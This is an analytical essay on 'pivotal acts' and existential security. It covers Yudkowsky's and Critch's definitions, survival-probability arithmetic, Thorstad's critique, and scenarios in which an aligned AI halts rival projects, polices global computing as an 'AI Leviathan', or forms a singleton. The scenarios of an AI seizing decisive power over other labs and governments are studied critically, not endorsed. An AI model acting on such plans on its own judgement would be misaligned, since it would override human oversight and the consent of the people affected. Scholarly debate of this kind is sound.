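# Pivotal acts: whether aligned superintelligence or brain emulation could permanently lower existential risk

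## What is a pivotal act, and how does a pivotal process differ?

A pivotal act is an action that moves humanity from a path where catastrophe is likely to one where it is not. People who use the term usually imagine someone doing this with a powerful artificial intelligence. The idea comes from AI alignment research, chiefly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who set it out in *Pivotal act*, a page on Arbital, a wiki about mathematics and AI. A pivotal process reaches the same kind of result through many people and institutions, none of which achieves it alone. The AI researcher Andrew Critch proposed that term in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) because he wanted the change of path but distrusted any single group that planned to bring it about.

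*Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is an AI that can do most intellectual work at human level or above. *Superintelligence* is an AI far better than the best humans at almost all such work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that many AI labs state something like it as their goal. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) roughly defines an AI as *aligned* if and only if it acts as its users or designers intend. Alignment is hard when the AI is powerful enough to do otherwise. *Whole brain emulation* would be a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to think and act as that brain would. A pivotal act should lead to *existential security*, which the research group Convergence Analysis defined in 2024, for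 AI, as a state in which existential risk is negligible, either indefinitely or for long enough that humanity can plan its future carefully.

### The definition and its guard

On Arbital, Yudkowsky defines pivotal acts as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". This excludes curing cancer and proving the Riemann Hypothesis, which would be valuable but wouldn't settle whether the first superintelligence is aligned. He also excludes making a billion dollars on the stock market and a very expensive treatment that adds five IQ points and works badly on people who are already clever. His candidates for acts that would count include enhancing human intelligence until the best enhanced people are plainly smarter than the smartest unenhanced people, and using an AGI built for limited tasks to stop hostile superintelligences from arising.

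Until late 2021, "pivotal" covered disasters as well as rescues, so an AI that turned the universe into paperclips counted as a pivotal event. Researchers found that this left them without a precise term for winning moves. It also confused simple questions such as how hard a pivotal act is, because the answer changes completely if destroying the world counts as one. The current Arbital page uses "pivotal" only for good events, those that decisively settle a win or drastically raise the probability of one. It calls bad events of the same size existential catastrophes, and uses "astronomically significant events" for both kinds.

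The definition is also *guarded*. A companion page, *Guarded definition*, explains that someone who expects others to stretch a concept can reserve a term for its narrow core, and that extending the term to doubtful cases is then unusually discourteous. In the example, Alice argues that a programme in evolutionary biology should fund her study of supermarkets, because people are natural objects and shoppers select their food. Bob retreats to the phrase "ecologically natural selection", meaning things like birds breeding in the wild, and it would be very bad manners for Alice to stretch that phrase to include supermarkets too.

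Yudkowsky expects people who want grants to push for a broader meaning of "pivotal act". Suppose a funder who worries that AI will wipe out humanity offers money for "AI safety". A paper on self-driving trucks and unemployed drivers is much easier to finish than one on controlling something smarter than its makers, and an applicant can always argue that it is relevant: unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries more hostile to each other, and hostile countries are harder to keep out of an AI arms race. Each link is possible, but Yudkowsky objects on Arbital that such reasoning admits nearly every project, because it relies on some broad factor, such as world economic growth or goodwill among nations, that a great many other things also affect. He concedes that nobody would need a strict definition if they could reliably estimate how much each project changes the odds of a good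 future. Because they mostly can't, he sorts projects by kind.

The drawback is that the term is only as good as its coiners' judgement, since *Guarded definition* requires them to agree before a new case counts. So it's fair to ask how well other people could sort cases using the definition alone.

### Where the line falls

Suppose engineers confine an AI so thoroughly that it can only prove preselected theorems in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the standard axioms of mathematics. A machine checks each proof and then discards it, so the engineers learn only that the theorem has a proof. Such an oracle might well be safe, and it would speed up mathematics, which alignment research uses. Yudkowsky nonetheless denies on Arbital that it is pivotal, because switching it on would leave the rules of AI development unchanged, the alignment problem unsolved and the world still in danger. He adds that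 if a reader thought of a brilliant use for the oracle that opened a direct path to safety, MIRI would reclassify it as a high-priority line of research. That seems right, and it means that whether a device is pivotal depends on the plan for using it, so "not pivotal" can mean only that nobody has found the plan yet.

The oracle illustrates a general difficulty with *limited AI*, meaning an AI built to do one bounded task rather than to shape the world in general. Something perfectly safe that can't do anything pivotal is trivial to build. Yudkowsky's examples are Google Maps and a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it. He wants to find a pivotal act such that an AI that does little else would be much safer to build than an unrestricted one. He thinks this is hard because most interesting tasks turn out to need general abilities. Much of the interest in the concept comes from that search, which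 is also why he cares so much about which acts count as pivotal.

He illustrates the general case with a deck of cards. The red aces are good superintelligences, and the black aces are fatal ones. The other cards are lesser AIs, such as chess programs, voice assistants, and systems that trade stocks. Dealing continues until an ace turns up or some other card stops the game.

If the deck holds *r* red aces and *b* black ones, the chance that the first ace dealt is red is *r*/(*r* + *b*), however many other cards there are and however fast they are dealt. A company that sells voice assistants because consumers want those and have no use for general AI has added a card that is not an ace, which leaves the odds unchanged. A joker that permanently kept every ace from appearing would be astronomically significant, though not necessarily good, since it would rule out the red aces too.

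In Arbital's analogy, a card that raises the share of red aces from 10% to 90% is pivotal. A card that raises it from 50% to 51% is highly desirable but not pivotal, because the game stays the same. The first change corresponds to cutting the chance of catastrophe by a factor of nine, and the second to cutting it by one fiftieth.

The definition doesn't settle where to draw the line between these cases. "Drastically" gives no number, so it's unclear whether going from 50% to 70% is pivotal. The headline definition also conflicts with the card game. By the standard of a large difference a billion years later, the 51% card ought to pass, because one percentage point of everything that might happen over that time is an enormous amount of expected value. Judged afterwards, the card would pass or fail by luck. On the simplest reading, it turned the last ace from black to red in one game out of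 a hundred, making all the difference in that game and none in the other ninety-nine. The 51% card is ruled out because a pivotal act must also change the nature of the game.

Yudkowsky offers two tests for that demand. The first is whether an act supplies something that would otherwise be wholly absent, rather than adding to a common pool. This is why he counts an AI that uploads a team of researchers and runs them at enormous speed, even though the researchers might still fail. The second is whether the best strategy after the act differs drastically from the best strategy before it. Both tests clearly rule out the truckers, but they are less decisive for intermediate cases. The Arbital page lists as borderline a unified world government with powerful monitoring of dangerous technologies, and a widely used gene therapy that brings everyone up to at least the equivalent of IQ 120. A world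 government would surely change everyone's best strategy. Whether it would change the odds by enough depends on how well the monitoring works and what the government does next, and the one-line description doesn't specify either.

Fifty separate measures that each added one percentage point would raise the share of red aces from 50% to 100%, yet none of them would be pivotal under Yudkowsky's definition. Some critics would drop the concept altogether for roughly this reason, since they expect safety to come from many modest changes. Whether modest changes do add up this way is an empirical question that a definition can't settle. It is probably most sensible to treat being pivotal as a matter of degree, with clear cases at both ends, and to ask how far a proposed act moves the odds and by what route.

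### Three things people mean by it

People cause much confusion by using "pivotal act" to mean any decisive good act, an act that stops rival AI projects, or an act that only buys time.

The Arbital definition is the broad one, since it doesn't require force, AI, or even a reduction in risk. Enhancing human intelligence qualifies, even though it doesn't stop anyone from doing anything. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against Maxipok, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's rule of thumb that altruists should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. It argues that many other interventions rival risk reduction in expected value. If that's correct, an act could be pivotal, making a large positive difference a billion years from now, without changing the probability of catastrophe.

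Yudkowsky uses the term more narrowly in *AGI ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. There a pivotal act is a large task, done with an AGI, that prevents other people from building an unaligned AGI that destroys the world. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train AI, are everywhere, and published algorithms keep improving, so he expects five more actors to gain the power to destroy the world within two years of the first. A lab that builds a safe AGI but does nothing decisive with it would not stop them. His example of a sufficient act is "burn all GPUs". He says he doesn't advocate this and offers it only as a rough, slight overestimate of the power needed. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* defines the term the same way, as using AGI to keep other AGIs from destroying the world.

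It matters which of these two a speaker means. The objection that pivotal acts are coercive applies strongly to burning other people's chips, but hardly at all to a treatment that makes willing patients smarter. Someone who defends pivotal acts by pointing to the gentler items on Yudkowsky's list still has to explain how those items would stop the next lab.

People in forum discussions also call an act pivotal if it delays dangerous AI by some years or decades. In the card game, this means dealing more slowly, which doesn't change *r*/(*r* + *b*). Yudkowsky makes the same point in *AGI ruin*, arguing that if all the powerful actors held back together, they would only postpone the deadline unless both hardware and software progress stopped completely worldwide. But a delay may be very valuable if someone changes the deck in the meantime. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported a proposal from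 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, to put off superintelligence until 2040 so that the world is ready when it comes. The value of that delay depends almost entirely on the readiness. It would be part of a pivotal change if alignment were solved by the end of those fourteen years, but would only postpone the gamble if similar labs were still using similar methods.

This boundary is also unclear. Yudkowsky's list of potential pivotal acts includes preventing hostile superintelligences "only temporarily", which he regards as the nice version, so a delay can evidently qualify. Under the definition of existential security, how long a delay must last depends on what the time is for. Convergence Analysis requires the expected time until the arrangement fails to be several hundred or several thousand years. By that measure, a pause of a decade or two is too short to count as existential security,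 though it can be a step towards it.

### Act, outcome and process

Critch takes a pivotal act to be a single, large act that is enough to turn humanity off a dangerous path and onto a safer one. He agrees that humanity as a whole should change course, but he objects to trying to get the entire change from a single agent-like entity, whether a person, an institution or an AI system. This is partly because he thinks the mere intention would frighten rival labs into desperate measures of their own. He therefore separates the *pivotal outcome*, the safer state of the world, from how the world gets there.

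Critch's example is an "AI immune system" in which the whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes far more secure. A network of emitters also stands ready to use non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses to shut down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI agents. Critch admits that the sketch needs many more details to be adequate, but he asks readers to assume it would work so he can discuss how it might come about. The same hardware could result from a pivotal act, if one institution imposed the system on its own, or from a pivotal process, if several states and companies each put a part in place, with some designing and building the emitters and others installing them in their own jurisdictions.

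Yudkowsky questioned this in the comments under Critch's post. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence would be used against countries that refused to submit. He argued that plans sound less scary when they are vague, and that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how scary these things are. His reply doesn't refute the distinction between a pivotal act and a pivotal process. Spreading a change over many actors still alters who decides and whose consent is needed, but the change may be violent either way.

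Early proposals for controlling nuclear weapons illustrate the difference between a pivotal act and a pivotal process. Convergence Analysis recounts that shortly after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Bertrand Russell argued that an international authority should control all uranium and have the sole power to make the new bombs. He thought the United States could bring this about alone by using its temporary monopoly to insist on disarmament in every country that would not enter a close military alliance with it, fighting one or two short wars if necessary. Albert Einstein also wanted a world government, but he rejected preventive war and hoped that the Soviet bloc would in time accept an offer of federation. In Critch's terms, Russell proposed a pivotal act and Einstein a pivotal process, both aimed at much the same pivotal outcome. Neither plan was carried out, and the Soviet Union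 tested its own bomb in 1949. Convergence Analysis judges that the world has still not reached existential security from nuclear weapons, because mutual deterrence works only as long as the nuclear powers behave roughly like rational agents.

For AI, the closest thing to Einstein's route is a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets out one that would halt the advance of AI capabilities before anyone creates an AGI able to automate AI research, and includes steps that different actors could take now towards such a treaty. The difference between an act and a process is a matter of degree, though. For example, two great powers could agree on a halt and then enforce it on everyone else, which would look very much like a single act to a third country.

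## Why would existential risk have to fall permanently?

Critch and Yudkowsky disagree about who should change humanity's path, but both want a lasting change, mostly because a constant risk, however small, makes catastrophe almost certain in the long run. The *hazard rate* is the chance of existential catastrophe in a given period if none has happened before. If it stays at *r* in every period, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for *n* periods is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which approaches zero as *n* grows.

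If existential risk stays at 0.1% a year, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving a century, a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 years, and less than one chance in 20,000 of surviving 10,000 years. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), which applies the same mathematics to AI agents failing at long tasks, calls a constant hazard rate the simplest model in survival analysis. At a constant 0.1% a year, the chance of survival halves every 693 years. Even cutting the rate to 0.01% a year would only make this half-life ten times longer. Convergence Analysis considers any non-negligible existential risk unsustainable because, given enough time, a catastrophe is all but certain.

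Survival chances also multiply across different threats. *Universal Doomsday* (2013) considers *N* independent threats and assumes that, for each one, every survival rate between 0% and 100% is equally likely. On average, a civilisation then has a 1 in 2 chance of surviving any one threat and a 1 in 2ᴺ chance of surviving them all. This isn't a forecast, because the assumption only reflects ignorance of the real rates. But even if a pivotal act removed all the risk from AI, a steady 0.1% annual risk from engineered pandemics would leave humanity with only a 37% chance of surviving the next 1,000 years.

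All this depends on the rate staying constant. If the risk is 1% this century and halves in every later century, the risks are 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, which add up to 2%. The chance that a catastrophe ever happens can't exceed the sum of the risks in each century, so humanity has at least a 98% chance of surviving forever. *What is existential security* quotes an example with a slower decline from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. If the risk starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each century, the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe is still just over 90%. If it stays at 1%, humanity lasts 100 centuries on average.

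A gradual decline in existential risk can achieve the same result as a single act. Ord thinks such a decline may be easier than it sounds, because some work, such as founding institutions to manage new dangers, lowers the risk in many later centuries at once. The number of dangerous technologies left to invent may also be limited.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, show that long-run survival is possible only if the hazard rate falls fast enough to have a finite sum over all future time. A rate proportional to 1/*t*, where *t* is the time elapsed, falls too slowly. If the risk is 1% in the first century, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third and so on, a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually.

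But "eventually" can be a very long time, since humanity would still have about an 87% chance of lasting a million centuries on that path. *What is existential security* also notes that a constant annual risk would be acceptable if it were tiny enough, since one in 100 trillion a year adds up to only about 1% over a trillion years. The argument only requires the total risk to be small over however long the future might last.

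### Why one safe AI is not enough

The same arithmetic applies to AI projects. Suppose, for illustration, that five projects a year each build an AI powerful enough to cause an existential catastrophe, and that each has a 2% chance of doing so. The chance that all five avoid catastrophe is 0.98⁵, or about 90%, so the risk is about 10% a year. After twenty years there have been a hundred projects, and the chance that at least one has ended in catastrophe is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

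If one of the five labs solves alignment completely but keeps the solution to itself, four risky projects a year remain, and the chance of catastrophe over twenty years falls from 87% to 80%. The lab's own AI is harmless, but the other four projects are no safer. This is why Yudkowsky demands in *AGI ruin* that someone use the first safe AGI to do something decisive. The *acute risk period* is the time in which some actor could build a catastrophic AI and nothing reliably prevents it. It continues until the remaining labs either adopt a safe method or stop.

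The 87% figure assumes that the projects fail independently. But the 2% might instead reflect doubt about something the projects have in common, such as whether their shared training method produces aligned systems. If there's a 2% chance that the method is fatally flawed, and otherwise it's perfectly safe, then a hundred projects together carry a 2% risk, all of it from the first project. In an intermediate case, if there's a 50% chance that every project carries a 4% risk and a 50% chance that none carries any, the average is still 2%, but the chance of catastrophe over twenty years is 49%. Real labs hire from the same pool of researchers and read the same papers, so they probably share many of their mistakes. For a given average risk, this kind of shared uncertainty can only lower the total.

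It also assumes that the risk per project stays constant. If labs learned from each other and halved that risk every year, the chance that any project ever caused a catastrophe would be about 18%. But later projects will probably build more powerful systems, which could raise the risk per project, and falling costs could increase the number of projects. If the number of projects doubled every year while the risk per project halved, the total risk would stay close to 10% a year.

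It also matters whether the danger comes from starting new projects, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call *transition risk*, or from living with existing technology, which they call *state risk*. They compare transition risk to Russian roulette, borrowing the comparison from the economist Charles Jones. In the example above, all the risk is transition risk, so the total depends on how many projects there are, not on how long they take. Spreading the hundred projects over two centuries would leave the 87% unchanged, while stopping for good after the first twenty would limit the risk to about 33%.

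State risk, by contrast, continues even if all development stops. If existing systems are dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe in any given year, freezing technology holds the hazard rate constant above zero, and catastrophe is eventually certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that under state risk, permanent stagnation makes long-run survival impossible. So a moratorium on AI could be nearly sufficient or nearly useless in the long run, depending on how much of the danger comes from new projects.

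### What is a single reduction in risk worth?

Many people who work on existential risk believe that reducing it even slightly is worth more than almost anything else. In the classic argument for this view, the philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. He judged the second many times worse because it would also prevent all the lives people might have lived later.

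David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, thinks this conclusion needs an assumption that its supporters rarely defend. Thorstad (2022) set out the argument in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, building on models by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. He revised it in *High risk, low reward*, published in *Philosophy & Public Affairs* in 2023. He is willing to grant that the future could be very valuable and that the risk today is high, but he asks how much of that future we gain by making one century safer.

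Suppose every century humanity survives has the same value *v*, and every century carries the same risk *r*. If humanity gets through this century, it gains *v* now, an expected *v*(1 − *r*) from the next century, *v*(1 − *r*)² from the one after, and so on, for a total of *v*/*r*. If an action cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, but doesn't change later risks, it raises the chance of obtaining that total by *f*·*r*. Its value is therefore *f*·*r* × *v*/*r* = *f*·*v*.

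The *r* drops out because a higher risk means more danger to remove now but also a shorter future to save, and the two effects cancel exactly. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Even removing all of it is worth only one century. If we count in percentage points instead, pessimism makes reducing risk less valuable, since a one-point cut is worth 0.05*v* when the risk is 20% but 0.5*v* when it is 2%.

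Later centuries may be worth more than this one. *High risk, low reward* includes a case in which value grows with the square of time, so that the tenth century is worth a hundred times the first. Such growth greatly raises the value of reducing risk, but mostly if the risk is already low. With a 20% risk per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5*v*, where *v* is the value of the present century. With a 0.2% risk per century, the same proportional cut is worth nearly 50,000*v*.

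Thorstad also considers an action that cuts the risk by a fraction *f* in every century, which is closer to what people want from a pivotal act. Its value is *f*/(1 − *f*) × *v*/*r*, where *v* is the value of one century and *r* is the starting risk per century. At a starting risk of 20%, a 10% cut is worth only five-ninths of a century, and a 90% cut is worth 45 centuries. Permanently lowering the risk from 20% to 0.01% (a 99.95% cut) is worth 9,995 centuries, so nearly all the value comes from the last part of the reduction. In this model, a pivotal act that made the world ten times safer, and no safer after that, would have a fairly modest value.

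Most people who argue that ordinary risk reduction is very valuable don't expect the risk to stay constant. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined that species on many planets acquire the power to destroy themselves. In his picture, some civilisations learn to limit what their members may do and survive this "time of perils", while others perish. Parfit and Ord have developed similar ideas. Thorstad calls this the *time of perils hypothesis*, the view that existential risk will stay high for a few centuries and then, if humanity survives them, fall to a low level.

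Suppose that the risk is 20% in this century and the next, and 0.01% in every century after that. If humanity survives this century, it gains *v* now and an expected 0.8*v* from the next century. It also has an 80% chance of reaching the safe era, which is worth *v* × 0.9999/0.0001, or 9,999*v*. Altogether that comes to about 8,001*v*. An action that cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of getting all this by 0.2*f*, so its value is about 1,600 *f*·*v*. A 10% cut is now worth 160 centuries, where with a constant risk it was worth a tenth of one. (Thorstad's text pairs the figure of 160 with a later risk of 0.1%, but this seems to be a slip, since his formula and table give 16 for that case.)

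The action and the risk in the first two centuries are the same in both cases, so the whole difference comes from what happens in the third century and later. The result also depends heavily on how long the perilous period lasts and how low the later risk is. If the period lasts ten centuries instead of two, the same 10% cut is worth 27 centuries, and if it lasts twenty, only three. If the later risk is 1% a century, the cut is worth 1.6 centuries even when the perils end after two. *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, a forum discussion of similar models, points out that a risk of 0.01% a *year* leaves about a 99% chance of surviving each century. Reading "0.01%" as yearly when the model means it per century therefore changes the answer about a hundredfold.

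One reply to Thorstad is that the action can have a high expected value even if we aren't confident that the perils will end. If we give a 10% chance to the path just described and a 90% chance to a constant risk of 20% for ever, the expected value is about 161 *f*·*v*. Even with a 1% chance it is 17 *f*·*v*. *Charting the precipice* (Bernard, 2023) quotes a similar argument from the researcher Carl Shulman. He thinks that civilisation is more than 50% likely to reach a robustly safe state, and that this makes its life expectancy almost as long, on a logarithmic scale, as if safety were certain. I think this is a good reply for anyone who gives a substantial probability to the perils ending. It's weaker for someone who gives that a very small probability, because many people doubt that we should stake everything on tiny chances of enormous gains.

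### What would end the time of perils?

Thorstad called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false" in 2022, but in the published version he claims only that it isn't well supported. Pessimists think the risk is high because people have invented powerful technologies. Thorstad's basic worry is that future technologies will probably be more powerful still, so by the same reasoning the risk should go up. Someone who expects the risk to fall a thousandfold has to explain what will bring it down.

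Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad finds this thin on detail, and where he can quantify the effect, he finds it too small. One example is unity. If a country contains 5% of the world's people, merging all countries into one actor would multiply the population its government cares about by twenty. Thorstad infers that unity could make reducing existential risk at most twenty times as important to that government. For the two countries that each contain over 15%, the factor would be less than seven. But this estimate covers only how much a government would care. A united world would also have no arms races and no other countries to leave the work to, and these differences might matter more than the twentyfold increase in concern.

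He is more convincing about space. People often suggest that settling other planets would make humanity safe, because no single disaster could then reach everyone. That would help against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the natural risk over the next century at only one in ten thousand, compared with one in six for all existential risks. A few colonists on Mars would be very unlikely to stop a misaligned superintelligence that already controlled the Earth. Settlements many light years apart might be safer, but they are probably millennia away, and the calculation above depends on the perils ending soon.

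Thorstad thinks growing wealth is among the best candidate explanations for a permanent fall in existential risk. In a 2020 paper, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they spend more on safety. The hazard rate would first rise and then fall, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Thorstad objects that Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of danger, while pessimists mostly fear new technology. Safety research can also be dangerous. Ord worries that technology for deflecting asteroids from Earth could also send them towards it. And safety is a global public good, so each country would prefer to let others pay for it.

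Trammell and Aschenbrenner have since built a new model, which they believe avoids Thorstad's criticism of the old one. In it, better technology directly raises the hazard rate, and a planner decides how much consumption to give up to lower it. Even a planner who cares little about the distant future will eventually give up enough for humanity to have a chance of surviving indefinitely, if two conditions hold. The value of extra consumption must fall quickly enough as people get richer, and spending all the gains from growth on safety must be enough to lower the hazard rate. In their worked example, with a hazard rate of about 0.1% a year today, the chance of long-run survival is about 65%. They chose some of the parameters for clarity, so this isn't an estimate for the real world.

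I think the new model resolves the objection about technology but not the one about public goods. It assumes a single planner who weighs costs and benefits for everyone, whereas the real world has many governments and several competing AI companies. An AI company that spends less on safety gets the whole advantage over its rivals but bears only a small part of the extra risk. If the world already had such a planner, there would be much less need for a pivotal act.

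Shulman's reasons are more concrete. He expects the rate of catastrophe to approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. *Duration of the time of perils* lists some of the technologies he has in mind, such as cheap detection, barriers and sterilisation that would make civilisation immune to biological threats. This explains what would lower the risk, but not how quickly people would build such defences compared with new weapons.

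He also expects aligned AI to block threats from misaligned AI. Thorstad sets this possibility aside in a footnote, including Nick Bostrom's suggestion that AI might put civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage existential risks. Thorstad says it raises too many questions for one paper. That's fair, but it means he doesn't challenge the route to safety that many of the people he criticises consider the most likely.

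Bernard examines that route for the research group Rethink Priorities. He breaks the case for the overwhelming value of reducing existential risk into 18 premises, including that some misaligned AI will seek power if nothing changes and that future animal lives won't be too bad. He doesn't assign a probability to each premise, but he thinks it's reasonable to have low credence in the whole case. He also thinks anyone who relied on this case alone would have to be comfortable acting on probabilities below 1%.

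A long list like this can make a conclusion look less likely than it is, because some premises may be unnecessary, as Bernard says, and others tend to be true together. Several premises concern how good the future would be, which we don't need to settle to ask whether the risk would fall. For that question, the important premises are that an aligned AI would be powerful enough to deal with both misaligned AI and the other existential risks, and that it could keep them under control indefinitely.

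## How could an aligned AI lower the risk for good?

An aligned AI could stop dangerous AI projects while people work on a lasting solution, enforce safety itself, or make civilisation so strong that a dangerous project would do little harm. An AI that is merely harmless does none of these. Otto (2023) concludes in *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* that aligning an AGI would create a lot of value but wouldn't in itself reduce existential risk. A reader objected that even one aligned AGI could help people detect and prevent other AGIs. Otto answered that it would have to either keep people from building them, which only a state could do legally, or defeat them once they exist.

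### A limited AI that buys time

Suppose a lab's limited AI carries out a task that keeps every other project from building a dangerous AGI. Researchers then use the extra years to work on solving alignment properly. The risk falls for good only once they succeed and humanity can build more general systems and lift the restrictions.

Yudkowsky's usual example of such a task, burning or melting all GPUs, is deliberately unrealistic. He thinks every act that would work is politically unacceptable, so he prefers to discuss one that he can honestly disown. He says an AI that acted physically all over the Earth, without hurting people or wrecking vital infrastructure, would be much harder to align than one built for the easiest pivotal act he can see. He didn't name that act when he said this, so readers can't check how much easier it is.

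Yudkowsky also uses the example to test proposals for aligning AI, asking whether each would work on a system able to shut down all the GPUs in the world. He says in *AGI ruin* that many clever proposals fail this test, because either the system couldn't do anything so powerful or it wouldn't be easy to align.

Yudkowsky counts this act as a success only if it also keeps people from networking new chips together, so that AGI development stays suspended until someone deliberately restarts it. However, ordinary processors can do much of the same work as GPUs, and chip designers could study the restriction and build hardware that escapes it. Whoever controlled the AI could presumably respond to each of these workarounds, but the AI would then be supervising the world's computing for years, which is no longer a very limited task.

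### Why one task might be easier to align than a general mandate

*Four visions of Transformative AI success* distinguishes helper AIs, which do what their supervisors want, from autonomous AIs, which do whatever they think is best. The builders of a helper at least know what they are aiming for, and the AI can learn what its supervisor wants by studying general human data and asking questions. An autonomous AI would invent new science and meet situations where no human knows what they would want, so its builders have to give it values that still make sense in those situations. The essay links the helper to *narrow value learning* and the autonomous AI to *ambitious value learning*.

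The difference between a helper and an autonomous AI isn't mainly how much it does unsupervised. According to the essay, an AI that designs a better solar cell is close to being a helper, even if it rents its own laboratory, orders parts and runs experiments with robots. An AI that talks its fundamentalist creators out of their mistaken beliefs is much closer to being autonomous, although it only thinks and chats. It has to judge what its creators would want if they thought more carefully, which they may have no interest in doing.

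Stopping dangerous AI projects lies somewhere between these examples. Someone has to decide which projects are dangerous and how much damage is acceptable, but the operators could settle many of these questions in advance. Researchers at MIRI therefore look for a *minimal* pivotal act, a concrete plan that an imperfectly aligned AI could carry out, so that nobody has to leave humanity's future to its judgement.

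But an AI with a limited goal can still have broad abilities. Yudkowsky points out in *AGI ruin* that an algorithm able to drive red cars can also drive blue ones. An AI that could stop every dangerous project could also do many other things, and he compares it to a nuclear core, which melts down unless people actively maintain the properties that prevent it. He also thinks an AI that could find and destroy GPUs anywhere on Earth probably wouldn't be much harder to direct at other targets. So the operators have to be trustworthy too, even if the AI does exactly what they ask.

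### How safe is safe enough?

Yudkowsky would consider alignment good enough if a powerful AGI could carry out a pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He doesn't ask for a mathematical proof of safety or an AI that shares human values exactly. He thinks a powerful AGI built with current methods would almost certainly kill everyone, so nearly all the difficulty is in getting the risk well below certainty. He expects that anyone who managed that could get the risk below 5% with slightly more effort.

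The difficulty of that last step depends on where the remaining risk comes from. If it comes from several separate flaws, engineers may be able to find and fix them one by one. But if the 50% reflects doubt about whether the whole method works, more effort on the same method would do little to reduce it.

The bar is also a poor rule for deciding when to go ahead. Let *p* be the chance that the attempt itself ends in existential catastrophe, and *q* the chance that people use the time it buys to reach lasting safety. The chance of a good outcome is then (1 − *p*)*q*, or 40% if *p* is 50% and *q* is 80%. In the earlier example of five risky projects a year, humanity had only a 13% chance of getting through twenty years, so the attempt would be a great improvement. If the chance of lasting safety without the attempt were 80%, the same attempt would halve it. Even cutting *p* to 5% would give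 only 76%, still slightly worse than not trying. So people who agree about how well someone could align the AI may still disagree about pivotal acts, only because they disagree about how bad things would be without one.

### An AI that enforces safety

Convergence Analysis uses the term *AI Leviathan* for a single well-controlled AI, or an agency equipped with AI, that can enforce existential security. Someone first builds an AI far more capable than anyone else's. The AI, or the agency that controls it, then finds and stops unauthorised projects for as long as necessary. The first developer might impose this arrangement on others, as Russell wanted the United States to do with nuclear weapons, or several countries might set it up together.

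The idea is closely related to what Nick Bostrom calls a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton needn't involve AI, since an effective world government would qualify. An AI Leviathan could be the singleton itself or its police force. It could also have authority over AI alone and leave countries to run their other affairs. But an agency able to overrule any government on AI could overrule it on other matters too, so keeping its authority narrow would depend on its alignment or on the people who control it.

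An AI Leviathan would need enormous reach. *Four visions of Transformative AI success* says that, with the right algorithms, human-level AI could probably run on a single consumer GPU. A permanent ban would then eventually require either an end to all progress in algorithms or police going house to house to confiscate hardware. The essay treats this as a reason to give up on a permanent ban, but it could equally be a reason to want an AI to enforce one, since no human police force could easily watch every computer in the world.

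An enforcer must also be much better aligned than an AI built for a single task, because it has to behave well indefinitely. It has to keep its goals as technology changes, and recognise dangerous projects of kinds that its builders never imagined. Convergence Analysis admits that the plan doesn't say who should build the AI, or how to ensure it represents humanity's collective interests. Samuel Hammond, who wrote a series of essays on AI and the state, argues for a "bounded" leviathan that humans can still control. But making the AI easier to correct might also make it easier for malicious or foolish people to misuse.

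Convergence Analysis also proposes a test of whether a Leviathan is worth building. Under this test, we shouldn't build one if the first sufficiently powerful AI is more likely to have bad goals than an international moratorium is to succeed without a Leviathan. We should instead compare each plan's chance of success, after allowing for what happens if it fails. Suppose there's a 30% chance that the AI has bad goals and a 20% chance that the moratorium succeeds. Under the test, we would reject the Leviathan, although it has a 70% chance of working and the moratorium has only 20%. A moratorium can also break down without ending the world. If humanity has a 50% chance of surviving a failed moratorium, the moratorium offers a 60% chance of survival overall, which is much closer to the Leviathan's 70%.

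The choice also depends on how a single dominant AI compares with many competing ones. *The polarity problem* includes a thought experiment in which each new AGI has a 10% chance of being aligned. If the first AGI takes control and prevents all others, there's a 10% chance that the AGI in control is aligned. If ten AGIs appear, each with an independent 10% chance, there's a 65% chance that at least one is aligned but only one chance in ten billion that they all are. Ten AGIs would therefore be much better than one if a single aligned AGI could protect people from the other nine, but much worse if a single misaligned AGI could destroy everyone.

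### Growing too strong to threaten

A commenter on *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* thinks aligned AI could provide this protection without any special act. If people can trust an AI to do AI research and to run industry and security forces, it could advance technology as far as possible and build a huge industrial base using unclaimed resources in space. A misaligned AI built later might catch up in technology, but it would still have only a tiny fraction of the resources.

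The commenter expects this wealth to pay for overwhelming defences, including the kind of protection against biological threats that Shulman describes. Defenders could find every software flaw that a much poorer attacker might discover, and could send millions of drones and interceptors against each nuclear attack. Some technology might still let a small group destroy a much larger civilisation, perhaps by triggering a collapse of the vacuum. The commenter argues that the stronger civilisation would discover any such technology first and could safely enforce a ban.

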